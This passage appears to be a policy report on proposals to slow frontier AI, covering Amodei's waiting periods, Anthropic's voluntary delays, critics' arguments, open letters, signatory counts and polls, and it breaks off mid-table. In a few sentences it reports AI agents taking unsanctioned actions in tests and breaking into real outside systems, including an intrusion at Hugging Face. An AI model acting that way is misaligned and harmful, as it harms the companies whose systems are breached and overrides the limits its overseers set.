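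In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that monitoring and alignment would constrain progress in the near term, and that society would "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. If the answer were "not much", the limit might rise only as people became more capable, which could take decades and might look a lot like a ban. Altman calls this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it and what would happen to a lab that didn't.

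OpenAI's leaders say they want shared standards because the company's September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and they did not know whether rivals were taking comparable care. Amodei faces the same difficulty. In September he asked for limited antitrust exemptions so that labs could coordinate, but he also wants a law because he doesn't think self-regulation is enough.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, object that scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in the future. If they are right, approving models one at a time can't work, whoever does it. They warn that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This could be worse than no review if the approval reassured people who would otherwise have demanded stronger action.

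Amodei concedes that testing must improve and that interpretability methods are still limited. His embedded evaluators would at least examine how the company had trained the model and whether staff had followed their own safety practices, as well as the finished model itself. They could catch a careless company, but they would find it much harder to show that a model was safe, even if the company had been careful.

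The checkpoint's effect then depends on what the agency does when the evidence is inconclusive. If it blocks the model, and Westover and Sheffield are right about the state of the science, the checkpoint becomes a halt with no end date, which is close to what MIRI wants. If it lets the model through, their warning about the stamp of approval comes true. Amodei's outline puts the burden on the developer to meet the requirements before proceeding. But the agency would write those requirements, and it could choose ones that existing tests can satisfy.

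### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to impose. During the 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Safety work is exempt, as in Amodei's proposed law. He says the company may lengthen the period over time. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to the pressure on labs from investors and competitors. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement. In the illustration above, a 14-day wait lowers the maximum by only about a tenth for a developer that takes 120 days to build a model.

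Delaying the next model is a larger sacrifice. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, from November to January. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. According to The National, he said the company acted "proactively" and that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

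Anthropic says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will follow. The company has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until it gets better at flagging misuse.

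If Amodei is not satisfied with the progress by January, he will extend the pretraining delay. In that respect the delay works like a checkpoint, except that Anthropic sets the standard and decides whether the company has met it. METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, may be able to tell outsiders whether the company used the time well, but it can't make Anthropic wait longer.

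Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, likes many of the ideas in Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill on frontier AI safety, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. The draft contradicts two of the essay's main points, because Amodei's pacing rules would allow models to be blocked without an imminent danger and he wants states to be free to pass stronger laws.

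Anthropic has a better record in the states, where it backed safety transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. Those bills required much less of it than a regulator with the power to stop its next model would. Amodei had also called for a government power to block dangerous models in June, which makes it harder to explain why his company supported such a weak version four months later. Bullock believes people at Anthropic privately call the bill a mistake, but he finds that account implausible.

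Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his plan as possible a top priority as chief executive. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, though he says he would love to be wrong. He wants somebody to write the bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.

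## The case against any imposed slowdown

Many opponents of an imposed slowdown don't object to a company slowing down on its own. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied "go ahead". According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he added that the labs should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also thinks each lab should take the time it needs when it finds a problem. In an interview reported in The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), he said he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination".

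Sacks and Zuckerberg both expect self-interest to keep companies careful. Sacks points to the damages a lab would owe if its product enabled a serious cyberattack. Zuckerberg says Meta held back its Muse model for several months of extra safety work (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so liability deters small disasters better than large ones. Careful companies also make mistakes. Zuckerberg published a long essay on the future of AI days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

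### Losing the lead to China

Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, that "whoever wins AI, wins." The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In person, however, he acknowledged a need for some regulation, without saying what kind, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also accepts "some guardrails" but opposes a moratorium because he thinks China would overtake the United States.

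In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that even a two-month lead is very valuable because labs copy each other's innovations within months. A policy that delayed American releases by a single month could therefore let foreign models get ahead. He thinks falling behind would almost certainly harm national security more than any particular problem that comes up during development.

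Amodei's own figures lend this some support. He says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If a 60 to 90-day wait delayed every American generation by two to three months and Chinese labs did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to six generations. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because developers could build during the wait. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American warnings fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down.

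Amodei's answer is to lengthen the American lead and use some of it for safety. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese remote access to data centres, and act against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Zuckerberg supports the existing chip controls but would protect distillation, because developers of open models rely on it. He also concedes that if American labs got more than a few months ahead, taking longer over new risks might be safer. So he and Amodei disagree partly about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up.

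MIRI's researchers would reject the whole comparison, since they expect nobody to win a race to build something that nobody can control.

The rivalry argument counts against any slowdown that binds only one country. It is weaker against a pause by one lab, because other American labs would continue, which may be why Sacks can tell Anthropic to go ahead and pause. A sunset clause does little to answer the argument, since an 18-month halt could use up America's entire lead. People who oppose a slowdown mainly because of rivalry could more easily accept a long pause that included China than a short one that didn't.

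### What a delay would cost

Zuckerberg helped found Biohub, a research organisation that aims to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century. He now expects AI to make that possible much sooner. He also thinks faster science is the long-term answer to the dangers science creates, because researchers can develop treatments and defences as new threats appear. On this view, a slowdown would lead to more deaths by delaying both cures and defences.

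These opponents have not put a number on the loss, but a rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a one-year delay meant that 10 million people died whom AI-discovered treatments would have saved. About 8 billion people are alive today. The delay would save as many lives as it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by

10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800.

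Someone who thinks the delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5% should accept it, because that reduction is 40 times what is needed to justify it, but someone who puts the total risk at 1 in 10,000 should refuse, since even removing all of it would save too few lives. The calculation leaves out lost income, which would strengthen the case against delay, and people not yet born, whom supporters of a slowdown often count. Still, it suggests that deciding whether to delay requires some estimate of the danger as well as of the harm from delay.

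The loss also depends on what the rule forbids. Under Amodei's waiting period, medical researchers would lose only the help that better models would have given them during the delay. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to spread the benefits of AI faster, and they could do much of that with the models they already have.

In a post quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman wrote that safety measures such as monitoring have "significant costs", but he thinks the slowdown will be well worth them.

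This argument applies to every slowdown, including voluntary and worldwide ones, but it gets stronger as the delay gets longer. Someone persuaded mainly by lost cures might therefore accept a delay of a few months but oppose one of 20 years.

### Rules that favour the largest companies

Sacks has accused Anthropic since at least October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), in August 2026 he called federal testing of models before release a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

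Amodei's November essay met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to the summary of Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Sacks responded the same day by attacking the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a draft bill that he says Anthropic's lobbyists are promoting. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his concern that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help better-funded labs. He also worries about open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can run and modify them. A start-up adapting such a model would "presumably" inherit every obligation in the bill, he says in a passage quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

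Other critics criticized the people who would run the system. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never discussed aligning the officials who could switch it off. He expects large labs to write the rules and shut everyone else out. David Strom, in Hot Air, alleges that the outside evaluators would come from a movement tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay to its next model, and notes that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of over a month.

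Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He may be right, but sincere people can still write rules that help their employer. The better reply is that Congress could raise the threshold to 10²⁷ operations, or exempt most start-ups with the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable" for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He also objects to the government approving models before release, and a narrower bill would not address that.

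Trump gives almost the opposite reason for suspicion. He asked when industry leaders had ever requested rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A rule weak enough to protect Anthropic is unlikely to be strict enough to ruin it.

Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win bad cases, but the courts would become fairer if everyone had one. He wants many people and companies to have powerful AI so that they can check one another, and he sees open models as essential to this.

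Zuckerberg also identifies a serious problem with this plan. A self-improving system might, in theory, get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. Such a system, running on 1% of the world's computing power, would slightly outweigh the other 99%. He wants companies like Meta to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. A speed limit on self-improvement that applied to everyone might be a more reliable way to protect the balance he wants.

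The capture argument applies to rules imposed by law, and Zuckerberg extends it to coordination among the labs. It does not apply to companies that slow down on their own. Someone can also accept the argument and still support regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not trust Amodei to help write the rules but still wants governments to regulate the industry. An exemption would reassure start-ups more than an end date, because a small company can go bankrupt well before a temporary rule expires.

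### Doubts about the danger

Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in September, during a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Huang also thinks the risks are overblown. Sacks argued more carefully in May 2025 that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry but that people had hyped it far beyond the evidence. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg says that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would change course if harmful examples began to appear.

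Some researchers doubt that current methods can lead to superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. Albergotti argued in 2025 that models that do impressive scientific work still fail at simple tasks, so people will have to supervise them for the foreseeable future. Zuckerberg told Meta's staff in July 2026 that AI agents had improved more slowly over the previous four months than he had expected, according to Paul and Rozen's *Zuckerberg says AI agent tech is developing more slowly than expected*.

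If LeCun is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would do very little harm for now, because nobody is close to building it. A pause on all large training runs would be much harder to justify, since it would mean giving up useful products to prevent something that was not going to happen.

Amodei wrote in June that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable", citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei, has since reported that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. Anthropic has also told investors that four of its models broke into real outside systems during tests.

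These incidents show that today's agents can cause harm without being superintelligent, but not that people would be unable to stop them. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion without OpenAI's help. A sceptic could reasonably ask for more secure testing and still oppose a pause. Some of the best evidence is also secret. METR estimated that AI doing AI research might account for 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic can't reasonably expect people who already suspect its motives to trust evidence they can't see.

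Weak evidence is a much better reason not to stop development now than to oppose a triggered rule, which would do nothing until stronger evidence appeared. Zuckerberg comes close to accepting such a rule in his August essay, where he says that labs should "coordinate and adjust" if self-improving AI shows any sign of harmful behaviour. Choosing a trigger that comes early enough is difficult because, in biology for example, the first clear harm could be an epidemic.

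### Temporary rules that might never end

A sceptic who would accept a short pause may still fear it would outlast its purpose. Officials usually get more blame for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one, so they have reason to keep a restriction. Companies that have paid to comply may come to like a rule that keeps out competitors. And if nothing goes wrong for several years, supporters can credit the rule, and opponents will struggle to prove it was unnecessary.

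An extendable waiting period like Amodei's could outlast its purpose in this way, and so could the open-ended data centre moratorium. Even a short review can cause a long delay if models have to queue for it. Sacks complains that American regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft.

Earlier cases would support the fear that a temporary rule will become permanent if legislatures kept renewing a restriction after the original reason for it had gone, or if officials raised the standard whenever an industry came close to meeting it. A rule that stays in force because the danger remains would not support that fear. With AI, a warning sign would be an agency that repeatedly extended the wait without any new finding about risk. Earlier moratoria can also test the opposite fear, that companies will wait for a temporary rule to expire.

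This is an objection to indefinite restrictions. People who hold it should be easier to win over with a firm sunset clause than any other opponents, provided they trust Congress not to renew the rule out of habit.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of the disputes between the three positions are factual. Trump, Amodei and MIRI's researchers disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, how quickly China would catch up, and whether tests can show that a model is safe. Zuckerberg expects widespread access to AI to make computer systems more secure, because more people can find and fix flaws. His prediction depends on defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, which researchers can measure.

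People who agreed on all the facts, including the probabilities, could still disagree about values. They could give different weight to the claims on society of patients who might die during a delay and of everyone who might die in an unlikely catastrophe. People also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Zuckerberg would restrict individuals' access to AI only when "truly required", while Sanders and Casar would make companies get permission before they build advanced systems.

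Supporters and opponents of a slowdown also disagree about power. MIRI's researchers would accept intrusive monitoring of chips and scientists to keep anyone from building superintelligence too early, while Zuckerberg would accept wider access to dangerous tools to keep a few institutions from controlling them. Trump treats American leadership as a goal in its own right, but MIRI would give it up in exchange for a worldwide halt. A temporary rule could allow time to settle some of the factual questions, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks the government should not license AI at all.

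## Who has joined calls to slow AI, and on what wording

People who disagree about facts and values can still sign the same demand. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies signed a request to the US government. One signatory thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, and another promised to fight any attempt to pause forever.

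### Five public statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the pause letter of March 2023. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause that included "all key actors", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Musk, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers on the list. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

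Two months later all three signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction written by another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The statement committed nobody to a pause, a law or any other action. Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed it, as did two men who later co-founded Musk's company xAI. Meta's executives did not sign.

In October 2025, FLI issued another call, this one to prohibit superintelligence. The first to sign included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). By July 2026, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

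*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from inside the AI companies, asked the US government only to help prepare the means of slowing down later. The public list of signatories had 1,134 names when akrolsmir (2026) copied it on 28 July, and Willison later gave a total of 1,324.

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts issued the most demanding text on 29 September 2026 (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints it. The signatories want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI immediately, and investors to pause financing. They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, which probably includes some already on sale. MIRI's draft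 treaty would let people keep using existing models, so on this point the signatories asked for more than MIRI.

| Statement | Demand | Time limit or condition | Who signed | Who stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Immediately pause" training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | "At least 6 months"; a government moratorium if labs do not act quickly | More than 1,000 at first, mostly academics and technology figures | Heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
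| Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | None | Hundreds of scientists and public figures, including those three heads | Meta's executives |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" | 71,390 by July 2026, from left and right | Chief executives of the leading labs |
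| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for developing tools "to deliberately pace the frontier" | None; no slowdown yet | 1,134 to 1,324 AI company employees | Almost everyone at xAI |
| Civil society call, September 2026 | "Immediate global moratorium on the development, deployment and sale" of frontier AI | Until five conditions hold | More than 60 organisations and experts | The AI companies, which would have to stop work |

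The five conditions in the civil society call are independent certification before release, disclosure of safety spending and failed tests, legal duties to prevent harm with criminal liability for executives, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance. Companies could meet some of these on their own, but others would require new laws in many countries. A moratorium that lasts until all five are met might continue for many years, and signatories did not have to specify a duration.

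### Cost, end dates and the people who stay away

At first sight, the table suggests that AI companies' own people sign statements that require nothing of their employers. The chief executives signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing. More than 1,000 employees signed the July letter, which left every lab free to continue at full speed. Calls that would have stopped work at the leading labs drew few or no signatures from those labs' leaders.

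End dates explain less about who joined. The pause letter had the shortest minimum of any halt in the table, and the lab heads still refused it. A separate call in September 2025 asked governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must never cross, with no end date. Fast Company (2025) names an OpenAI co-founder, a Google DeepMind scientist and Anthropic's head of information security among its supporters. These are only three names, but they suggest that people in the labs can accept a permanent limit on things their company doesn't plan to do.

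Comparing which texts the same person signed is a better test than comparing totals, because it partly removes differences in outlook. Amodei signed the extinction statement and the July letter but neither of FLI's demands for a halt. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who backed the red lines, also signed the extinction statement and the July letter. Dean Ball publicly attacked the superintelligence statement in 2025, then signed the July letter in 2026 as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said he did not know whether AI development would ever need to slow down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

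The rise in signatures has other possible explanations. The July letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and people who signed it might have refused the same text in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the request, so their employees could sign with their employers' approval. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies had also grown. OpenAI had fewer than 1,000 employees in early 2023 and more than 10,000 by LinkedIn's count in July 2026, so signatures would have risen even if opinion had stayed the same.

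Staff may also be afraid to sign. The Hill describes a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Six of them stayed anonymous. So did 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the July list, nearly a quarter, even though two of the largest employers supported the July letter. Presumably far fewer staff would have put their names to a demand that those employers opposed.

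The figures for each company suggest that beliefs matter as well as cost. An estimate quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, divides the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's, although both companies endorsed it and a coordinated slowdown would hurt both in similar ways. This is probably largely because Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI risk. The Google figure is probably too high because some of the signatories worked elsewhere in Google. About 96% of the combined workforce did not sign, but many may never have heard of the letter before it came out.

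At Meta, 62 people signed, including the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Weeks later, Meta's chief executive said he saw no need for the industry to coordinate. A tally of corporate positions would therefore leave out staff who disagree with their leadership about slowing down.

Governments don't always join calls that require less of them either. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed a call for mandatory testing, common standards and perhaps a new United Nations institution, but not for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list. For a country with leading labs, submitting to international verification may be a considerable burden even without a slowdown.

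The five statements were written in different years, by different people and for different audiences, so comparing them can't separate all these causes. The evidence fits the idea that AI companies' leaders stay away from calls that would require immediate sacrifices. It much less strongly suggests that adding an end date would persuade them to join.

### How the July letter attracted so many people

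thezvi credits three choices of wording. The drafters asked for preparation and not for a slowdown. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause". And they left the nature of the danger vague, so that nobody had to endorse a particular estimate of the risk.

An unpopular demand can hurt people who never signed it, as the word "pause" did. In the thezvi post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the writer recalls being glad of the 2023 letter at the time, and now calls that a mistake. Opponents spent years using the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted an immediate pause.

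The vague wording let people sign for different reasons. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that the speed of progress still surprises her after a decade in the field. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that the companies must coordinate to slow. His colleague Geoff Penington used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder to find. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

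Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, thinks the drafters gave up too much for this breadth. He objects to the phrase "emerging risks" because readers may take it to mean the security failures of the past month, while some signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. Both groups can support "security measures", but he considers these futile once self-improvement is under way. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it, arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatories.

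Both could be right, since the letter gave the demand for coordination much more weight in Washington but left open when anyone should slow down. Many of its signatories would probably object if a senator cited it in support of a moratorium.

### Why people with different aims sign together

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements". Judges on the same court, for example, often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the deeper principle, which the case doesn't require them to settle. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI, arguing that people concerned with its immediate effects and people concerned with its long-term dangers could work for the same policies without first settling which matters more.

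The statement that Bannon and Rice signed drew people with different concerns. FLI's press release gives no reasons from either of them, but it quotes other signatories. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, fears a lethal technology escaping human control. They could all sign a 30-word call for a prohibition without agreeing on why superintelligence is bad.

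Signatories didn't have to agree on what the 30-word statement meant. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. FLI announced it as a prohibition, and the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. Signatories can read it as a delay if they expect scientists to solve the safety problem within ten years, or as a permanent ban if they think scientists never will.

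Ball objected to the condition about proof of safety. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if FLI had simply said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He couldn't see how existing research would continue while people waited for the proof, and he feared that only a global body with enormous power could enforce the condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supports slowing down, replied that the drafters had probably added it to win over people like Ball. thezvi doubts that Ball would really have stayed silent. Still, his reaction suggests that adding a condition doesn't always make a demand easier to accept. It may reassure people who want a way out of the rule but alarm those who look closely at who would administer it.

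FLI's president, Max Tegmark, defended signing first and settling the details afterwards. He argued that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that governments can restrict child labour far more easily than superintelligence. Tegmark's analogy shows that a vague demand can be worth making. But Ball's point matters more once campaigners seek legislation, because lawmakers have to choose definitions, and each choice may drive away some signatories.

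Political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith offer a different account, the advocacy coalition framework, which they developed from the late 1980s. They study groups that work together on one policy for a decade or more, and they sort the members' beliefs into three layers:

- Deep core beliefs, such as religious faith or views on human nature, which people almost never change.
- Policy core beliefs, about what is wrong in a particular field and who should fix it. These hold a coalition together.
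- Secondary beliefs, about particular rules and methods, which members give up fairly easily.

FLI's campaigns fit Sabatier's framework well. Between 2023 and 2025, its demand changed from a pause of at least six months to a prohibition with conditions, mostly a secondary change in his terms. FLI kept its central belief that companies are racing to build systems they can't control. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed both texts. FLI also joined *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Pause AI.

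It is less clear whether all these groups form a coalition in Sabatier's sense. Members of such a coalition coordinate their work over years, which signing a declaration does not require. Bannon and Rice may never have discussed AI with each other. If the teachers' union and the Christian groups lobby together for the same bill and stay together when sponsors amend it, Sabatier's framework will fit them well. If each group returns to its own issues, Sunstein's looser idea will fit better.

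Economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* gave an unflattering explanation of why groups with different motives support the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could use the Baptists' arguments in public while passing a law that also pleased the bootleggers.

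European critics are similarly suspicious of the American labs that called for a slowdown in September 2026. *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* (Forsdick, 2026) reports that the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw "self-interest" in leading companies asking everyone else to slow down. The French AI company Mistral accused them of trying to "consolidate their market position". Mistral has its own commercial reasons to oppose a rule that would keep it from catching up.

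In this case the labs would be the bootleggers, and campaigners with no shares in them would be the Baptists. OpenAI helped draft the July letter, which fits this account. Anthropic did not sign a letter defending open-weight models the same month, which also fits because those models compete with its own, although the company says it has never advocated banning them. But Yandle's bootleggers sold more when the law took effect, whereas a rule that made every lab wait would delay Anthropic's and OpenAI's next products. A leading company would gain from that delay only if it valued keeping its lead more than the lost sales.

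The labs' behaviour over legislation would help to show whether they are bootleggers. A bootlegger supports rules that fall mainly on competitors and resists those that bind its own business. Anthropic's backing for the weak federal draft in October looks bad on this test, and its six-week delay to its own next model looks better. Neither proves what its leaders believe. Campaigners may care less about motive than about the risk that a company with mixed reasons could leave the alliance as soon as a bill became expensive for it.

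### Present harms and future catastrophes

In 2023 the sharpest opposition to the pause letter came from people who also wanted to restrain AI companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, replied within days. They objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds while companies exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power. They wanted regulation of what companies were already doing. Others suspected that executives liked talking about extinction because it made their products sound powerful and distracted from complaints about existing ones.

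The people who worried about extinction mostly denied that anyone had to choose between addressing that risk and addressing AI's other harms. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should confront the threat to human existence while dealing with misuse and misinformation. This didn't answer the worry that politicians would have time for only one or the other.

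In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In three survey experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines about catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. All groups were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

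These experiments suit the question they address, because random assignment means the headlines caused the change, not some prior difference between readers. But a survey respondent can worry about two things at once, while a congressional committee with ten hearings a year or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Critics who feared that extinction would dominate the political agenda could therefore accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's findings and keep their complaint.

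By autumn 2026 many rights groups had stopped treating existential risk and AI's more immediate harms as rival concerns. Those who signed the September call cited experts' warnings that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and in the same paragraph they listed fraud, surveillance, weapons systems and lost entry-level jobs. Two weeks earlier, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had warned of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives" in a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, signed the September call and had already joined the 2025 appeal for red lines, as it reports in *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*.

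The escaped agents probably helped bring together people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about catastrophe. A breach of a real company's systems harms that company now and is a small example of what the second group had predicted. A moratorium on frontier AI is also one of the few demands that serve both groups, but they would find it harder to agree on when to lift it. A safety researcher might be satisfied once developers could reliably control their models, while the September signatories would still want human rights law, corporate liability and controls on AI in hospitals and banks.

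### What polls show about "slow", "pause" and "ban"

Campaigners for slowing AI often say the public agrees with them. FLI released a poll of about 2,000 US adults alongside its October 2025 statement. In the press release's words, 64% thought superintelligence should wait "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo.

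The 5% doesn't support Tegmark's conclusion that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because the other 95% include people with no opinion and people who only want somewhat stricter rules. The 64% better measures support for FLI's demand, but CAIS describes it as the share who think superintelligence shouldn't be created "at least until" it is proven safe. That group could include both people who would never allow it and people who would accept a short wait.

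Three other surveys worded their questions differently. Gallup surveyed Americans in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that focuses on technological rivalry. YouGov polled British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, surveyed Americans in 2023, and its older figures are included because it asked about both slowing and banning.

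| Survey | Sample | What people could support | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
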